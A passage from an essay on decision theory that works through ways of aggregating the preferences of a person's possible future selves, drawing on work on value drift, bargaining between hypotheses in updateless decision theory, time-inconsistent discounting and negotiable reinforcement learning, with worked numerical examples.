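| 1 | 41% | 28% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 0 (excluded) | 83% | 17% | 0% |

If Ana gives the recruit a weight of 0.2, the group gets nothing, but travel gets twice as much as it does when she excludes the recruit. Excluding the recruit also discards her preference for travel over the house, which she may have had long before she met the group.

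A lower weight also suits Ana's uncertainty about how she would come to hold the recruit's values. Suppose she thinks that, if she becomes the recruit, there is an 80% chance that pressure will have produced her values and a 20% chance that she will have reached them freely. She can treat these as two possible recruits with the same ratings and exclude only the first. The second then has a fifth of the original weight, which gives the 0.2 in the table. With a single cut-off, Ana would have to admit or exclude both together, and a slight change in her evidence could move 30% of the inheritance.

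The argument for excluding these selves completely is that low weights give little protection against very strong desires when the chooser adds up utilities. If the group's methods made the recruit care ten times as much instead of three, the house would have the higher total only if her weight were below 0.12. Similarly, giving the reluctant adopter's later self a thirtieth of the total weight is enough to justify the nudge. When a process strengthens desires as well as changing their object, the chooser would have to lower the self's weight further as the desires grew stronger, and excluding the self is simpler.

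Ana can exclude the recruit's preferences and still care what happens to her. People don't let a drunk friend decide whether to drive, but they make sure he gets home. Ana could ignore the recruit's wish to enrich the group and still count her need for somewhere to live if she left.

### When selves judge each other's preferences

So far Ana alone has decided whose values to discount. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider a society whose members think some of the others have wrong preferences. Members may object that these preferences lead to harmful, inefficient or morally unacceptable outcomes. However, they may be willing to compromise with those who agree that the preferences are wrong but think society should accept them anyway.

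Segal and Zhou offer two methods, each with two stages. In the first method, each member of society corrects everyone's preferences as she thinks fit and combines the corrected versions. Society then combines the members' results. In the second method, society combines everybody's views about each person's preferences, one person at a time, and then combines the corrected preferences of all the people.

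Ana could use either method with her three selves. Suppose the parent thinks the recruit's preferences should not count at all and replaces her ratings with zeros. The traveller regrets how the recruit came by her values but thinks they should still count, and the recruit agrees that they should. Nobody objects to the parent's or the traveller's ratings. If we use averages to combine the views and then add up the results, the second method works like this:

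- The recruit's ratings for the house, travel and the donation become 0, 2 and about 6.7, which are two thirds of the originals.
- The totals for the three options are 14, 12 and about 8.7.

The first method gives the same totals. The options score 14, 10 and 2 on the parent's corrected table, and 14, 13 and 12 on each of the other two selves' tables. Averaging the three sets gives 14, 12 and 8.7. In effect, the selves' disagreement about whether to exclude the recruit gives her a weight of two thirds.

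The methods agree here because the order doesn't matter when we add up a table of numbers, but it can matter for other rules. Suppose the parent and the recruit both rate the same option at 10, but each thinks the other's rating of it should be 0. If each adds up her corrected ratings and society takes the lower total, the result is 10, because both totals are 10. If society first takes the lower view of each rating and then adds, the result is 0, because both ratings become 0. Segal and Zhou prove that their two methods yield the same ranking only if the aggregation rule is a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

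A rule that adds the logarithms of utilities also has this form. Nash's rule does this when the disagreement point is 0, since maximizing the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities. To exclude the recruit under this rule, Ana would have to leave the recruit's ratings out of the product, because replacing them with zeros would make the product zero for every option.

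Ana might welcome this approach because she would no longer be the only judge. It also removes the advantage of condemning everyone else. If the recruit retaliates by striking out the parent and the traveller, two of the three selves still accept each set of ratings, so every self has a weight of two thirds and the options return to their original order.

The approach is less suited to possible selves in other ways. Members of a society can state their views, and they have reason to compromise because they have to live together. Ana's selves at 45 will never meet, and she has to guess what each would think of the others. The reasons Segal and Zhou list also concern the consequences of preferences, while Ana objects to how the recruit's preferences were formed. She could still use that objection to decide how to correct the ratings.

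A harder problem is that the recruit helps to decide whether her own preferences count. If the group's methods corrupted her values, they probably corrupted her view of those values too. Without her vote, the parent and the traveller would be evenly divided, and the recruit's weight would fall from two thirds to a half. But Ana could take away that vote only by first deciding that the recruit's history disqualifies her.

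## Limiting each self's say to its own time or branch

Ana would have less reason to worry about the recruit's vote if it covered fewer decisions. Under *local aggregation*, a self has a say only over her own stretch of time or branch of events. If the limit is by time, Ana at 25 consults only the selves she could become in the next few years, and each later self does the same. If the limit is by branch, the recruit helps decide what happens if Ana joins the closed group, but not what happens if Ana becomes a parent.

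### Consulting only nearby selves

Ana can predict who she will be at 30 much better than who she will be at 45. She probably shares most of her values with her 30-year-old self and can imagine that self's point of view, so she is less likely to misjudge how strongly she will want things at that age. Other people will also have had less time to influence her by then. If Ana at 30 then consults Ana at 35, and so on, she only ever compares selves who know each other well.

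But even if each self approves of the next, the last may horrify the first. Stuart Armstrong describes such a chain in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) to criticize coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI guided by people's better-informed wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the better-informed people would also have more self-control or be more able to change themselves, so each version of a person could shape the values of the next.

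Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague a boundary and includes all living things. Viruses make the boundary of life vague too, so Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be art in anything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

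Armstrong doesn't claim that this would happen, only that it could. He might trust the person he wants to become to do the right things, but not to want to become the right person several steps later. An objector may say that he should respect the final values because he would reach them by a path he wanted. Armstrong replies that seeing where the path leads gives him a reason to change it, though he isn't sure whether to give up altruism, learning or the power to alter his own motives. He adds that torture could make him accept any values, so the last self's values don't carry weight merely because that self started out as him. That is true, but the chain he describes has more in its favour than torture does, because each self takes the next step willingly.

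A chain with numbers shows how willing each of them can be. Suppose Ana at 25 gives nothing to strangers. At every age, the life she likes best is one in which she gives 10 percentage points more of her income than she does now, and she likes other lives less the further they are from that. If she now gives *x*%, her rating for giving *y*% is:

U(y) = 10 − |y − (x + 10)| / 5

She reconsiders every five years, and at 55 she reaches 60%, where we can suppose that she has nothing more to spare.

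| Age | Gives now | Rating for staying there | Rating for the next step | Rating of that step by Ana at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10% | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 35 | 20% | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 30% | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 45 | 40% | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 50% | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Each self rates taking the next step at 10 and staying put at 8, and the self who has just taken it rates the step at 8 and staying put at 6. Any weighted average of these two neighbouring selves' ratings therefore favours the step. Yet Ana at 25 rates giving 60% at 0 and continuing to give nothing at 8.

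Adding up the ratings of all seven selves does not help. Giving 60% scores 38 and giving nothing scores 14, because most of the selves have values that the drift produced. To change the result, Ana at 25 would need more than four times the weight of each of the others.

### Asking the first self about the end point

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* discusses the same kind of drift. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. If every version of Gandhi would accept a successor who is 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is a killer. Time can have the same effect. A man playing a computer game at midnight wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more. The essay suggests that he commit early in the evening to a stopping point that stands out, such as midnight, so that he won't later treat it as just another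 time. Ana could similarly commit to giving a tenth, a traditional figure that is also her favourite.

Another remedy is to let the first self judge the end point as well as the next step. A commenter on Armstrong's essay, writing as nigerweiss, proposes that an AI should refuse to change a person's values if she would now object to the consequences, including any later changes that would follow. He also considers a looser rule, which allows only two or three steps away from her present values. The outcome for Ana depends on the rule:

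| Rule | Ana ends up giving | Rating by Ana at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each self approves only the next step | 60% | 0 |
| No more than three steps | 30% | 6 |
| Ana at 25 must also find each result at least as good as giving nothing | 20% | 8 |
| Ana commits herself to a tenth | 10% | 10 |
| Ana refuses the first step because she foresees the last | 0% | 8 |

The three-step limit is the least secure of these remedies, because nigerweiss would let the person revise it later. Once Ana gives 30%, she will prefer 40% and want to raise the limit. But there is a case for keeping chains short. Another commenter, Nancy Lebovitz, notes that many values come from experience, and that people can extrapolate only so far about experience they haven't had.

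Judging the end point avoids the need to find the faulty step. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky imagines showing Armstrong's chain to an AI as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asks which step to forbid first and under what general rule. One reader blames the first step and another the last. Ana's six steps are exactly alike, so a rule applied to each step separately couldn't forbid the sixth and allow the first.

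One drawback is that the first self may be the one who is wrong. nigerweiss accepts that a committed racist would never agree to become someone who isn't racist. Lukas Gloor compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor argues that the first self should have no vote on the result until he has gone through all the arguments for it, since his own values may already have implications he would find just as strange.

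A third proposal tries to address both worries by having the first self and the last self argue. The last self's values stand only if the first self comes to accept them. Ana at 25 could then learn from Ana at 55 without simply deferring to her. Another reader asks how to tell persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation, especially if the last self considers hypnosis a respectable way to communicate. Ana would need the same tests she applied to the recruit's history, such as whether she would still be convinced after a good night's sleep.

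These tests also have to cover enough of the chain. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* distinguishes errors that become obvious after a step or two of extrapolating someone's wishes from small errors that accumulate over thousands of steps. Short trials catch the first kind early, but only long trials reveal the second. If Ana compared each self only with the one five years earlier, she would notice a sudden jump from nothing to 60% but miss the same change spread over thirty years.

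Armstrong suggests that another sign of trouble is when many starting points lead to only a few end points. The process then determines the outcome more than the person's original values do. This happens in Ana's chain, since she finishes at 60% whether she begins at 0% or 40%. A reader objects that any search for the best answer may have many starting points and few acceptable results. This seems right, so convergence alone can't show whether Ana has found the truth or just been led there by the process. Her horror at the end point doesn't settle that either, but it gives her good reason to examine the arguments before she takes the first step.

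### Preferences about other branches

Limiting each self's say to her own time doesn't resolve conflicts between the parent, the traveller and the recruit, because all three are 45. But if the trust accepted conditional instructions after all, each self would get her favourite use of the money on her own branch, and no self's preferences would affect what another receives.

This works if each woman cares only about how Ana uses the money on her own branch. The parent's wish for a home fits this condition, because a house is no use to her on a branch where she has no family. But the recruit may want the group to feed the hungry whoever Ana becomes. Suppose the three selves have equal weights and the recruit's ratings of the house and the donation apply to every branch. On the parent's branch, the donation then scores 12, with 2 from the parent and 10 from the recruit, while the house scores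 10, all from the parent. The simple sum therefore favors donating the parent's money to the group, even though the recruit doesn't exist on that branch.

Pettigrew's rule avoids this by counting only the selves who exist on each branch. Every self on a branch rates the whole course of events there, so the rule does not limit a self's say to its own time. The retired Fernando has no say over a life in which he dies at 40, but he has a say over what his younger self does in a life where he retires.

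Garrabrant takes a different approach in *Respecting your Local Preferences* (2022), which allows some preferences to reach across branches and confines others. Two thirds of his imagined agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. There are five kinds of world the agent might be in, and an hour's work in world *i* is *i* times as useful as an hour in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of time the agent spends working in world *i*. If the wish to play is one party to a Nash bargain, with a disagreement point of 0, the agent maximises:

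(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this exploits the wish to play. Someone may care equally about saving every world, but the part of him that wants to play a game wants to play it in his own world, and games in other worlds don't make up for missing it. Before he knew which world he was in, that part would have chosen equal playing time in every world over more playing time in total.

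He therefore replaces the single player with five, one in each world, who divide the original third of the bargaining power between them:

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × Π (1 − pᵢ)^(1/15), multiplied over the five worlds

Multiplying each player's utility by 10*i* doesn't change which plan is best, and neither does raising the whole expression to the fifteenth power. The result is a product of fifteen numbers, in which the total useful work appears ten times and each player's scaled utility once. These numbers always add up to 150, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Each must therefore be 10, so 10*i* × (1 − pᵢ) = 10, which gives pᵢ = 1 − 1/*i*.

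The last column below shows what happens if the agent instead strikes a separate bargain in each world and ignores all the others.

| Time spent working | One player for all worlds | One player in each world | Separate bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| World 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| World 3 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| World 4 | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| World 5 | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| **Total useful work** | **12** | **10** | **10** |

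With a player in each world, the agent gets some time to play in every world. He still works 80% of the time in world 5, more than the two-thirds weight of his wish to save the world would justify by itself, because the same wish in the other worlds, where work is less useful, also counts in world 5. Bargaining separately in each world achieves the same total of useful work but reduces average playing time from about 46% to 33%, although the players in worlds 4 and 5 get more time. Garrabrant concedes that there could be an argument for playing more than his plan allows, since the parts of the agent in other worlds are not there to enforce their wishes.

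Ana can treat the recruit's wish to feed the hungry like the wish to save the world, and keep her other selves' wishes local. If the disagreement point is 0 for everyone and the three selves have equal bargaining power, the group gets one eighth of the money on the parent's branch and none on the traveller's. The parent's utility is then 9, compared with 2 under the simple sum.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

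Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) considers a similar conflict between an AI's hypotheses about human values, when the AI doesn't yet know which one is true. Each hypothesis corresponds to one of Ana's possible selves, and the world in which it is true corresponds to that self's branch. Only one of the hypotheses is true, just as at most one of Ana's three selves will exist, and the AI has to choose a plan for every case in advance.

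In the essay's example, the AI believes that humans value either only rainbows or only puppies, and it considers the two equally likely. It will find out which within three seconds of starting. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Puppies are harder to make, so filling a universe with them is worth 90 if humans value puppies. The AI follows updateless decision theory, so it picks the plan with the highest expected utility according to its starting beliefs.

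| Plan | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, each hypothesis assigns value only to what the AI makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. Fitting the plan to the world scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, against 50 for always making rainbows. In the second column, each hypothesis also assigns value, on the same scale, to what the AI makes, or would have made, in the other world. Always making rainbows scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while fitting the plan to the world still scores 95. So the AI will make rainbows even after it learns that humans value only puppies.

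Demski calls hypotheses of this second type *nosy neighbors*. He argues that it is hard to rule out valuing something in a world that never comes about, odd as that may seem. For example, someone might run a detailed simulation of the other world inside this one, or care about structures that exist only in mathematics. He rejects giving these hypotheses a probability of zero because human values may be like this.

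His solution is a Nash bargain between the hypotheses. The fallback is the plan an AI would follow if it simply acted on what it learned, which here means making what humans value in each world. According to *Geometric UDT*, the AI should choose the plan π that maximises:

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)], multiplied over every hypothesis Hᵢ

E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of plan π if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and π_b is the fallback. The essay also describes a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, so that splitting a hypothesis into near-copies matters less. As in any Nash bargain, we have to exclude plans that leave any party worse off than the fallback would. Otherwise, as one commenter notes, two losses could multiply to a large positive number.

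In the example, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would change these to 200 and 0, so the bargain excludes it. More generally, let *r* be the total amount of rainbows across the two worlds, where filling one world counts as 1. The hypotheses get 100*r* and 90 × (2 − *r*). Any change from *r* = 1 helps one and hurts the other, so the AI has no reason to abandon the split. (The plan of making the opposite in each world also has *r* = 1 and does equally well, so the bargain needs a tie-break in favour of the fallback.)

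We can also describe the split as the result of different probabilities. If the AI gave rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50%, every plan would have the same expected utility. Demski contrasts the AI's honest starting beliefs with the fair ones that bargaining would produce. Here, a shift of less than three percentage points is enough to stop the AI from favoring rainbows in both worlds.

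Bargaining may replace this split if both hypotheses can gain from a trade. Suppose rainbows are worth 30 in the rainbow world and 100 in the puppy world, while puppies are worth 90 in the rainbow world and 30 in the puppy world. Under the fallback, each hypothesis controls its own world and gets 30. If they swap worlds, the rainbow hypothesis gets 100 and the puppy hypothesis gets 90, so bargaining selects the swap.

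### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thinks always making rainbows is the right answer in the original example. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the AI is in, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspects that people find this disturbing only because real humans want the AI to follow a good process for learning their values, a preference the example leaves out.

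Demski agrees that the AI should make rainbows if people's preferences really are half for rainbows and half for puppies. But if the 50% measures uncertainty about what people truly value, he thinks the AI should try to satisfy their true values, because always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who value only puppies. He sees the disagreement as being about whether to maximise an explicit estimate of expected utility or to take an option that is better by one's true values, even when one doesn't know what they are.

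His figures support a weaker claim. If the true values are rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the split only 100, so the split is not better in every case. It does guarantee at least 90, while always making rainbows could yield nothing. But an AI that maximises expected utility has already allowed for that risk, so it needs some other reason to prefer the split.

Ana has such a reason if she thinks she owes something to each woman she might become. The parent will live with the result on her own branch, and her rating of 2 for the donation already includes her concern for the hungry. If Ana uses the split as the fallback, the group gets none of the money on the parent's branch, because the parent already has 10 there and any donation would leave her worse off. With a disagreement point of 0 instead, the group received an eighth of that money, so the formula by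 itself doesn't protect the parent. Someone who thinks feeding the hungry matters more than who Ana becomes may reasonably reject the split.

Bargaining also breaks down when two parties want exactly opposite things. Suppose Ana might also leave the group and become an ex-member, whose rating of each plan is the recruit's with the sign reversed. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other. If the parent and the traveller made a trade that left these two unaffected, the recruit and the ex-member would each gain 0, so the product of all the gains would be 0, the same as for the fallback. Demski accepts that one such pair can block every gain, and that near-opposites cause trouble too. The problem is worse for an AI that considers a very broad range of hypotheses, because every utility function may then have an exact opposite, in which case no plan can improve on the fallback for all of them.

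One fix is to leave any party who can't gain out of the product, provided nobody ends up worse off than under the fallback. The parent and the traveller could then trade, but the fix doesn't help if every possible improvement hurts someone. For that case, Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition broad enough to be very likely to include people's real values. If Ana did the same, she would have to decide which of her possible selves to leave out.

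## Changing the aggregation as time passes

At 25, Ana gave credences of 0.3 to becoming the parent, 0.5 to the traveller and 0.2 to the recruit, and travel scored highest. Suppose the trust lets her reconsider at 35, when she has two children and her credences have moved to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Under the same rule, the house now scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and travel scores 1.

This change is harmless because it comes from new information she could have planned for. At 25 she could have decided to buy the house if she had children by 35, and at 35 she would still want to follow that plan. A chooser is *time consistent* if she still prefers her plan when the time comes to carry it out, provided she has learned nothing unexpected.

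Changes in the weights are harder to plan for. Suppose Aneri is a few days into police training. When she weighs the preferences of her current and later selves, she always gives three quarters of the weight to the self who is choosing and one quarter to the other. She now rates a future with some independence at work at 6 and one with close supervision at 4. Once she has absorbed the values of the job, she will rate them at 3 and 8. Independence therefore wins today by 5.25 to 5, but supervision will win later by 7 to 3.75. Aneri can foresee this reversal, which happens even though her rule stays the same, because "the self who is choosing" refers to a different self each time she applies it. The set of selves being counted can also change under a fixed rule, as when a rule that counts only present and future selves drops one every year.

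### Pettigrew on unstable preferences

Pettigrew uses the word *instability* for Hild's problem, in which a group's preference depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. He connects it to change over time by extending the example of adopting Sophie from five years to ten. If he ignores her temperament, each of his selves rates being her father at 2 and not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. If he treats an introverted and an extroverted Sophie as separate outcomes, and gives equal weight to his present self and his selves in five and ten years, adopting scores 0. He again responds by using a sufficiently detailed description.

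The example is weaker than it looks because his calculation gives Sophie an even chance of each temperament on every path, including paths on which he will have become certain of one. If we use the probabilities that his later evidence would support, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions. A reversal requires later selves whose confidence the chooser doesn't share, such as the father who trusted a horoscope. The woman's gamble from earlier involves such selves, so Hild's problem remains.

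Pettigrew treats shifting weights separately. He accepts that they often make people exploitable, like a theatregoer who pays for a *Hamilton* ticket in the morning and pays again in the afternoon to swap it for *In the Heights*. As in his answer to Ahmed, he denies that this makes them irrational.

He supports this with a comparison to credences. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet, will also accept bets that are sure to lose money. Her problem goes beyond the risk of meeting a cunning bookmaker, because results by Mark Schervish and others imply that some coherent set of credences would serve her better on average over all the bets she might face. But calculating that average requires a single utility function to score every bet, and the theatregoer's utility function changes between morning and afternoon.

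I think this is a good defence against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't settle whether she should leave her wallet at home in the afternoon.

### Selves who differ in patience

Aggregates can be inconsistent even when nobody gives extra weight to the self who is choosing. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups that choose a stream of benefits over time, such as households and committees. They apply their results to a single person with several motives as well. Each member values a stream c₁, c₂, … by

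Uᵢ = Σ δᵢᵗ × uᵢ(cₜ), summed over every period t

Here uᵢ(cₜ) is what member *i* gets from the benefit in period *t*, and δᵢ is her *discount factor*, the share of its value that a benefit keeps for each period of delay. Each member is consistent on her own because her discount factor never changes.

Their theorem covers group utility functions that are smooth and respect unanimous preferences. If such a function is also time consistent, it must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator. By time consistency they mean that the ranking of two streams doesn't depend on when they start, or on periods in which the streams are identical. They note that this is close to keeping to a plan, as long as the group evaluates streams in the same way in every period.

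The patient and impatient selves from the earlier example have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging their valuations gives a benefit 0.70 of its immediate worth if it arrives in one year and 0.53 if it arrives in two.

| Choice | Value of 10 | Value of 13.5 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 13.5 in one year | 10 | 9.45 | 10 |
| 10 in one year or 13.5 in two years | 7 | 7.155 | 13.5 |

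Today the two selves jointly plan to wait for the 13.5. A year later, they face the choice in the top row and take the 10.

The averaged group is more patient about distant delays because the impatient self cares little about distant benefits. At ten years, the patient self supplies more than 99% of the combined weight. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum of selves with the same tastes and different discount factors has this *present bias*. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined selves value a benefit *t* periods away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its immediate value. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive behavior.

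Ana might try to prevent reversals by giving the group a constant factor of 0.7. But suppose someone offers a gain of 47 now, a loss of 140 in a year and a gain of 100 in two years:

- Impatient self: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2
- Patient self: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2
- Group: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Both selves want the offer, but the group refuses it. The geometric average of the two factors, about 0.67, fails here too. It avoids the problem when the choice is between single payments at different dates, because any factor between the two selves' own factors then favors the option they both prefer. Jackson and Yariv say that the problem arises with streams spread over more than two periods and disappears if all the selves have the same discount factor.

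Majority voting is no better, because it avoids a reversal over time but can produce a cycle. Suppose three selves with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare a level income with two ways of rearranging it. Plan B adds 1 in the first year, subtracts 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Plan C adds 2, subtracts 6 and adds 3 in the same years. Plan B beats the level income by two votes to one, Plan C beats Plan B by the same margin, and so does the level income against Plan C.

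Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for others. In a UCLA laboratory, 60 subjects each made 38 choices that set the payoffs for groups of three. Some choices came in pairs, in which one was a delayed version of the other. In one pair, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whatever the subject chose. The subject could choose an immediate benefit of 105, which gave the members payoffs of 105, 105 and 80, or a later benefit of 160, which gave them 32, 144 and 80. When both benefits were postponed by a period, the payoffs were 21, 95 and 80 for the earlier benefit and 6, 130 and 80 for the later one. Someone who maximizes the group's total payoff chooses the earlier benefit in the original version, by 290 to 256, and the later one in the delayed version, by 216 to 196. More than a third of the subjects switched in this way.

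Over all the pairs, Jackson and Yariv classed 75% of the subjects as present-biased and only one as time consistent. The others were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

The subjects in the experiment didn't wait for anything, and the payoffs they saw already included the discounting. Impulsiveness therefore can't explain the reversals, which makes the experiment a clean test of aggregation. (People chose in much the same way in extra sessions that showed the benefits and discount factors separately.) But the experiment is weaker evidence about how someone would treat her own later selves, because the subjects chose for strangers and never had to abandon a plan they had made.

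### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar impossibility and proposes a way round it. His subject is artificial agents that pursue several objectives, though his main example is human procrastination. A person values a day's play at 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work at 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. She adds up the two values:

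| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

She plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. Tomorrow she faces the same table, so she plays again. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this can happen with any rule that depends only on the present situation. He assumes that each objective and the aggregate maximise expected utility, that the aggregate is indifferent whenever every objective is, and that no objective is ignored. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no such aggregate is consistent over time. A consistent aggregate has to depend on what has already happened. The procrastinator needs to treat a second day of play differently from the first because she has already had one.

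His solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor each day. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68. Working from now on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so she goes to work as planned. The same adjustment keeps the patient and impatient selves to their plan of waiting for the 13.5.

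The drawback is that the first day's preferences now govern every later day. After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.001 and the weight on work about 0.35, so the wish to play has almost no influence, however strongly the person feels it by then. Pitis objects that people's preferences change and that the living should not be "stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". One remedy is to restore the original weights periodically, but the procrastinator would then take a day off at each reset.

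He prefers what he calls *historical discounting*, which mixes the inherited weight with a fresh one:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

Here γᵢ is the objective's discount factor, γ is the aggregate's, and η is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the past counts. The fresh weight is the weight the person would give the objective if she were starting now. Suppose η is 0.95, γ is 0.9 and the fresh weights are always 1. The weight of play falls to 0.58 on the second day, which is low enough for her to work, and eventually settles at about 0.11 instead of reaching zero. The weight of work stays at 1.

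Pitis then lets the person's values change. Over the first ten days, she gradually stops wanting constant play and starts to value an occasional day off. His results show how η trades the first day's wishes against the later ones:

| η | Best course | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
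| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first self gets nearly everything she wanted and the later selves still get their days off. This works well because the first self hardly cares what happens after fifty days. It would work less well for Ana at 25, who may care as much about life at 45 as about next year. If all her selves discount at the same rate and she sets η at 0.95 a year, the weights she chose at 25 still make up about 60% of the mixture at 35 and 36% at 45. Pitis's formula doesn't determine whether that is too much, and he treats the choice of γ as an open question about values.

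### When a self predicts badly

Weights can also change because the selves disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They have different values and different beliefs, and they want a *Pareto-optimal* plan, one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other by that party's own beliefs. He shows that under such a plan, each party's weight must change according to how well that party predicted what the machine observes:

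new wᵢ = wᵢ × Pᵢ(o) / Σ wⱼ × Pⱼ(o), summed over every party j

Pᵢ(o) is the probability that party *i* gave to the observation *o*. If two parties start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to what happens, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the same thing happens again, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

The formula follows from the fact that a Pareto-optimal plan maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where each party's expected utility uses its own beliefs. Each expected utility is a sum, over the possible observations *o*, of Pᵢ(o) times the utility party *i* expects after *o*. So once the machine has observed *o*, the rest of the plan weights the parties' expected utilities by w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o).

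Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Whatever its colour, each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If a robot splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them values the cake. With equal weights, it would always split the cake.

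But the bet has the same flaw as the woman's gamble. Whatever the colour, the robot produces a total utility of 30 when it could have produced 40. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Anyone who thinks such agreement gives no reason to act can reject Critch's conclusion, which relies on a Pareto condition that each party applies using its own beliefs. Pettigrew's rule uses only the chooser's credences, so it doesn't lead to these bets.

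If one of Ana's possible selves predicts badly, Ana would do better to trust that self's *credences* less and leave the weight of that self's values alone. Two people who have made a bet have little reason to complain when they lose, because each expected to gain. With predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, each expected to end up with 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the weight. Ana's possible selves have made no such agreement. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Ana's selves will never talk to each other. If the parent wrongly predicts that the closed group will collapse within five years, she has shown poor judgement about closed groups, but her family needs a home as much as before.

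The same arithmetic is appropriate when the weights measure how likely each self is to exist. Suppose Ana thinks she is equally likely to become the parent or the traveller, and then she falls in love with someone who wants children. If this was four times as likely on the parent's branch, her credences should move to 0.8 for the parent and 0.2 for the traveller. Critch stresses that his formula resembles this kind of updating algebraically but has a different meaning. Ana can easily confuse the two if she uses one number for both how likely a self is and how much that self matters.

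### Committing once or revising the plan

A chooser who settles her whole plan at the start and then follows it, as in updateless decision theory, has no reversals. The patient and impatient selves would decide today to wait for the 13.5, and next year they would wait.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses a repeated wager to show how strange this can become. A being called Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless chooser pays if the coin lands tails.

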